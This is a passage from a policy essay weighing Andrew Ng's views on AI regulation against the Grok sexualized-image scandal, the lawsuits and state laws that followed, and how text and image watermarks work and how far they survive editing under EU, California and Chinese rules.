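Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the center's estimate that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. That number is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Each represents about 230 images on X, so a few mistakes in judging age would change the total noticeably. Even if half of those judgments were wrong, the total would still be about 11,500.

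Most governments acted against the company as well as its users. The Batch's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, while India ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review Grok's technology. Britain said it would outlaw "nudification" tools, and its communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to it jointly. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue.

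X first limited image editing to paying users. On January 14, 2026, it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Baldocchi notes that the Associated Press could still make such images from a free account in California after xAI had announced limits. But the company could change the service for everyone within weeks, which the developer of a downloadable model cannot do.

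Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, according to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026). Police can therefore catch people at the point of use, but these arrests sometimes depended on a company that could see what users were doing and reported them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record of that use with a company.

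Some victims are suing xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, argues that Grok is a defective product. According to Baldocchi, courts have usually let deepfake victims sue only the individual offender because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. The defect argument is largely untested, but xAI is in a weaker position than a site that only hosts other people's uploads, because Grok made the images and posted them itself.

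#### Whether Ng's principle covers xAI

Grok on X, which has a very large audience, is an application by Ng's definitions. His main reason for sparing model makers is that they cannot control what others do, but xAI ran this service and could change it. Regulators could therefore require xAI to block these images without departing from his principle, even though xAI also built the model.

But the laws he has endorsed would not have done this. A victim suing xAI under DEFIANCE would have to show that the company knowingly made or shared the images. Take It Down applies only after an image is public. A platform has 48 hours to answer a request, and at the rate the Times reported, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualized images in that time. The law also covers "intimate" images, which people typically take to mean nude ones, according to The Batch, and many of Grok's images showed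 women in bikinis.

In the same article, the newsletter's editors supported regulations that "ban the use of AI or non-AI tools" to make sexualized images of identifiable people without consent. Such a ban would cover the bikini images. But the comment is unsigned, and it addresses the use of these tools without specifying what an operator must do to prevent misuse. Ng does not appear to have addressed operators' obligations under his own name.

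Minnesota has gone further than Ng probably would. Its law, in effect from August 1, 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a picture of an identifiable person to realistically show intimate parts that the original did not. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Ng could accept this for a service like Grok, but applying it to someone who releases a model for download would conflict with his principle.

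xAI sued on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but considers the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The European Union's own ban on nudification tools took effect in early December.

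The American measures place responsibility on quite different people:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who knowingly make, share or seek sexual deepfakes | Victims could sue for damages | Passed the Senate, no House vote |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who knowingly publish intimate images | Publishing without consent is a crime | In force |
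| Take It Down Act, platform part | Websites and apps | Remove images within 48 hours of a request | In force since May 2026 |
| Texas AI law | Developers and distributors of AI | No systems intended solely for making sexual deepfakes | In force since January 2026 |
| Minnesota nudification law | Website operators, software developers and others | Do not let users create such images | On hold during xAI's lawsuit |

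### State laws and federal preemption

Ng's support for deepfake bans is harder to reconcile with his wish to limit state AI laws, because states passed many of those bans. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues opposed the ten-year moratorium that Ng backed in 2025 and counted at least 27 states with deepfake laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Gonzalez and her co-authors, most of them state legislators, said it would prevent states from regulating AI in any way.

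That was an overstatement. The version the House passed exempted provisions with criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like other technology, so states could have kept prosecuting people for sexual deepfakes. Duties on toolmakers and civil laws written specifically for AI were at greater risk of being blocked. A Senate compromise would have cut the pause to five years and spared some state laws on child safety and the use of a person's likeness, but the Senate then removed the moratorium altogether.

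Ng did not discuss these exemptions in his July 2025 letter. He argued that states have fewer resources than the federal government to understand AI, and that a patchwork of state rules burdens businesses of every size. But a pause on state civil laws could have left some deepfake victims unable to sue, because without DEFIANCE they lack the federal right to sue that victims of real leaked images have had since 2022.

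Ng conceded that a ten-year blanket pause was perhaps "a step too far". His narrower two-year alternative fits his principle much better, because if Congress paused only the laws that regulate models, states could still punish people who misuse models.

In March 2026, Ng backed a White House proposal for Congress to override some state AI laws. Ng (2026) wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that states would keep control of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, but could not enforce laws that limit AI development. He did not mention deepfake laws. A ban on sharing sexual deepfakes restricts a use of AI, not its development, so by his description it would probably survive. Minnesota's law is harder to classify because it restricts a harmful use by regulating what software developers' products may do.

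## Whether watermarks are adopted and survive editing

Watermarks can do what Ng hoped in 2023 only if companies apply them and software can still detect them after people edit the content. Companies mostly left text unmarked until August 2026, when European law began requiring them to mark it, and a thorough rewrite can still remove the watermark.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At many points several tokens would do about equally well, and a watermark hides a pattern in the choices among them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme simple enough to work through by hand.

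Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret rule and the previous word to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a fixed share g green. The software then raises the scores of the green words a little, so the model tends to pick one when it has several good options. After "Barack" it will write "Obama" even if "Obama" is red, because no other word scores nearly as high. The lists change at every step, so readers don't see a pattern. A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words without access to the model.

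Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green words about a share g of the time. The detector calculates how far the number of green words, G, in a text of T words exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Chance alone would give about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a watermark raises the count to 90, z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would pass by luck about 3 times in 100,000.

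If someone rewrites the passage and 62 green words remain, z falls to about 2. Roughly one human-written text in 40 would score that high, so a teacher who acted on such scores would accuse many innocent students.

Short texts are hard to judge for the same reason. If 45% of the words are green, as in the example, a passage needs about 75 words to reach the threshold. Predictable text is also hard to judge because the model has few words to choose from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their detector on about 500 unedited passages of 200 tokens from a small model and caught 98.4%. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often ones the model had memorized from human writing.

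Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between near-equal candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey". SynthID-Text instead derives the choice from a secret key and the last few words, so anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although some critics argued that watermarking must make writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says quality suffers only in texts below about 150 words.

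### Editing and false alarms

Text watermarks survive light editing fairly well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-word text made up entirely of green words, with half the vocabulary green at each step. Even if an editor who knew the secret rule changed 200 words in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. They estimated that removing the mark from a long text means changing about a quarter of it or more. That calculation overstates the robustness of a practical watermark, which leaves many red words in the text from the start.

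The companies now using text watermarks are cautious about them. Anthropic expects some of the signal to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests also show that editing can weaken its watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Watermark detection may well catch a student who lightly edits a long AI-generated essay, but it will probably miss one who rewrites it.

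A strict threshold should make chance false alarms rare. At a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about three. Human text that repeats the same phrase many times could raise the rate, though a detector can avoid this by counting each phrase once.

A correct detection can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or only translated or heavily edited someone else's. When Claude only corrects the grammar, its changes may be too few to detect. A negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because it could have come from another company's model, which uses a different key. A teacher would need a detector from every major company and would still miss text from models with no watermark.

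Image watermarks make small changes to the pixels, or to the random noise from which some generators build a picture, and audio watermarks similarly alter the sound. Provenance metadata is stored in the file alongside the content. Many companies use a standard called C2PA, which adds a cryptographic signature so that software can tell if someone has tampered with the metadata. But OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove the metadata entirely. OpenAI therefore puts both metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images. The metadata can hold more information, and the watermark may remain when the metadata is gone.

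### What companies did voluntarily

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024, using what each had published by the end of that year. The average score for watermarking and provenance was 92%, compared with 53% across all the commitments. However, only eight of the companies made image or audio generators, and many of the others got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The eight averaged 84%, and Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

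Even the 84% shows only that companies published evidence that they marked their content and offered ways to check it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the marks survived editing, which is the difference between the robust system in Ng's first outcome and the weak one in his second. The table below therefore involves some judgment. It covers the seven companies whose pledge Ng praised and also draws on *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), a survey of image generators.

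| Company | What it did | Closest of Ng's outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Watermark and metadata in Gemini's images by 2025 | Robust system |
| Meta | Says it uses a watermark, metadata and visible marks, but had not released a detector for the watermark by 2025 | Perhaps robust, but hard to check |
| OpenAI | Metadata in images from 2024, with a watermark as well by June 2026 | Weak system, later strengthened |
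| Microsoft | C2PA metadata in images from Bing by 2025 | Weak system, if metadata is all it used |
| Amazon | Full marks from Wang and colleagues | Some system, of unclear strength |
| Anthropic | Had no image or audio generator to mark; announced a text watermark in August 2026 | No system until EU law required one |
| Inflection | Full marks, apparently because it had no image or audio generator | No system, and probably no duty under the pledge |

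Rijsbosch and colleagues looked beyond the signatories to 50 popular image generators, which they chose from Google search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each. One prompt asked for "A PhD student" and another for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for hidden marks.

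They found marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, though five of those marked only some images. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the team could not detect a secret watermark unless its owner had documented it or released a detector. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to lose. Four systems, or 8%, automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Five others had visible marks that users could remove or avoid, in some cases by paying.

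Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Most of those 40 were apps and websites built on someone else's model. Even when a developer watermarked images in its own product, the watermark was often missing from products that other companies built on its model.

Ng's forecast that competition would block watermarking was therefore too pessimistic about the largest image generators. Most of the leading companies used some of these marks, although no law in Europe then required them. The companies may have had reasons that Ng didn't consider. Many run a search engine or a social network, where they may face liability for harmful fakes. Training on AI-generated content can also make models worse, so developers benefit from being able to recognize it.

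His forecast was much more accurate for text. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them, according to *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* in The Verge. OpenAI began using a text watermark in ChatGPT only after the EU required one.

### The European duty to mark content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must make all generated text, images, audio and video detectable by software, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". It can use a watermark, metadata or another suitable technique.

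A deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, which under the Act also includes realistic fakes of places and events. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), AI text published on matters of public interest also needs a clear label. A company could therefore comply with the marking rule while a customer breaks the disclosure rule by posting a fake video without a label.

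Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026. A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until December 2 to mark the output of systems already on the market, but gave no extra time for disclosing deepfakes. Providers that fail to mark content now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

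The Act's marking duty resembles Ng's principle in that it applies to AI systems, such as an app or a website, and not to the underlying models. Someone who only publishes a model's weights doesn't have to watermark anything, but a company that builds an image app on those weights does. Article 50 is stricter than Ng in that it also covers open-source systems, which he would have exempted.

A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed it by November 18, 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the original White House group. Companies that only make models can also sign. Anthropic signed both as a maker of models and as a provider of finished systems.

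Anthropic and OpenAI have applied the law differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, though six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some developer settings. OpenAI announced on October 5 that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can choose whether to turn the watermark on.

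A student in Ohio can therefore get unmarked text from ChatGPT but not from Claude. Ng thought the more responsible company would lose customers in this situation. Anthropic says it will keep looking at ways to limit the watermark by region, and it will have a good reason to limit it that way if it starts losing business in the United States.

Few people can check text for these watermarks so far. Anthropic offers its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and schools, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. Both companies let the public check images for their marks. Limiting access to the text detectors makes it harder for people to test whether their edits have removed a watermark, but most readers still can't find out whether a chatbot wrote what they are reading.

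### Labels in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI generators with more than one million monthly users, a threshold similar to Ng's idea of reach. Companies that make these generators must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text, so it would not help a teacher check whether AI wrote an essay. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but in 2025 legislators passed AB 853, which moved the date to August 2, 2026. The same bill gave large online platforms until 2027 to start showing users the provenance data they find in files.

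China's labeling rules go further and took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025. They cover text as well as images, audio and video. Services must add visible labels in many cases and put hidden labels in a file's metadata. Platforms must look for those labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated, so the system doesn't depend entirely on whoever made the content. A customer can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it. This resembles the loophole Ng worried about in 2023, except that the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

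### Whether governments should require marks

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that labeling mandates fail to stop deception and burden honest users. The evidence on adoption and editing considerably strengthens this argument. An honest company will label its advertisement, while a fraudster can use a tool that adds no watermark or rewrite the text. If the public learns to expect labels, unlabeled fakes may become more convincing. Honest users may also lose part of their audience. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose views Uuk summarizes, cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Labels also do not show whether content is true, since a real photograph with a false caption needs no AI label and an accurate article translated by Claude carries a watermark.

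Nemecek and colleagues argued in 2025 that watermarking needs technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. On this view, watermarking has a poor record partly because each company chooses its own method and judges its own success. Wang and colleagues had to rely on companies' own documents, and Rijsbosch and colleagues could not test for Meta's watermark because they had no detector. An auditor could put every company's marks through the same ordinary edits, then publish how many survived and how often the detector flagged human work. Regulators could fine companies whose marks did badly. The EU can now impose fines, but its requirement applies only "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves plenty of room for dispute unless someone sets a measurable standard.

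OpenAI's reversal is good evidence that a mandate can get companies to adopt watermarks even when they worry about losing users. The Center for Data Innovation's point about fraudsters still applies, because better audits would help against careless users and ordinary editing but do little about someone who runs an unmarked model at home. A mandate is therefore easier to defend as a way to tell readers where most content comes from than as a way to stop determined deception.

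Ng's prediction that foreign providers would evade a mandate may still hold for smaller companies. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 40 apps and websites through Google and the App Store. Only three had a provider in an EU country, and 23 had no mark that the team could find. The Act applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, but regulators would have to find them and collect the fines.

Text can also cross borders after it is generated. A marketer in New York can publish unwatermarked ChatGPT text on a website that Europeans read, and a European watermark detector will find nothing.
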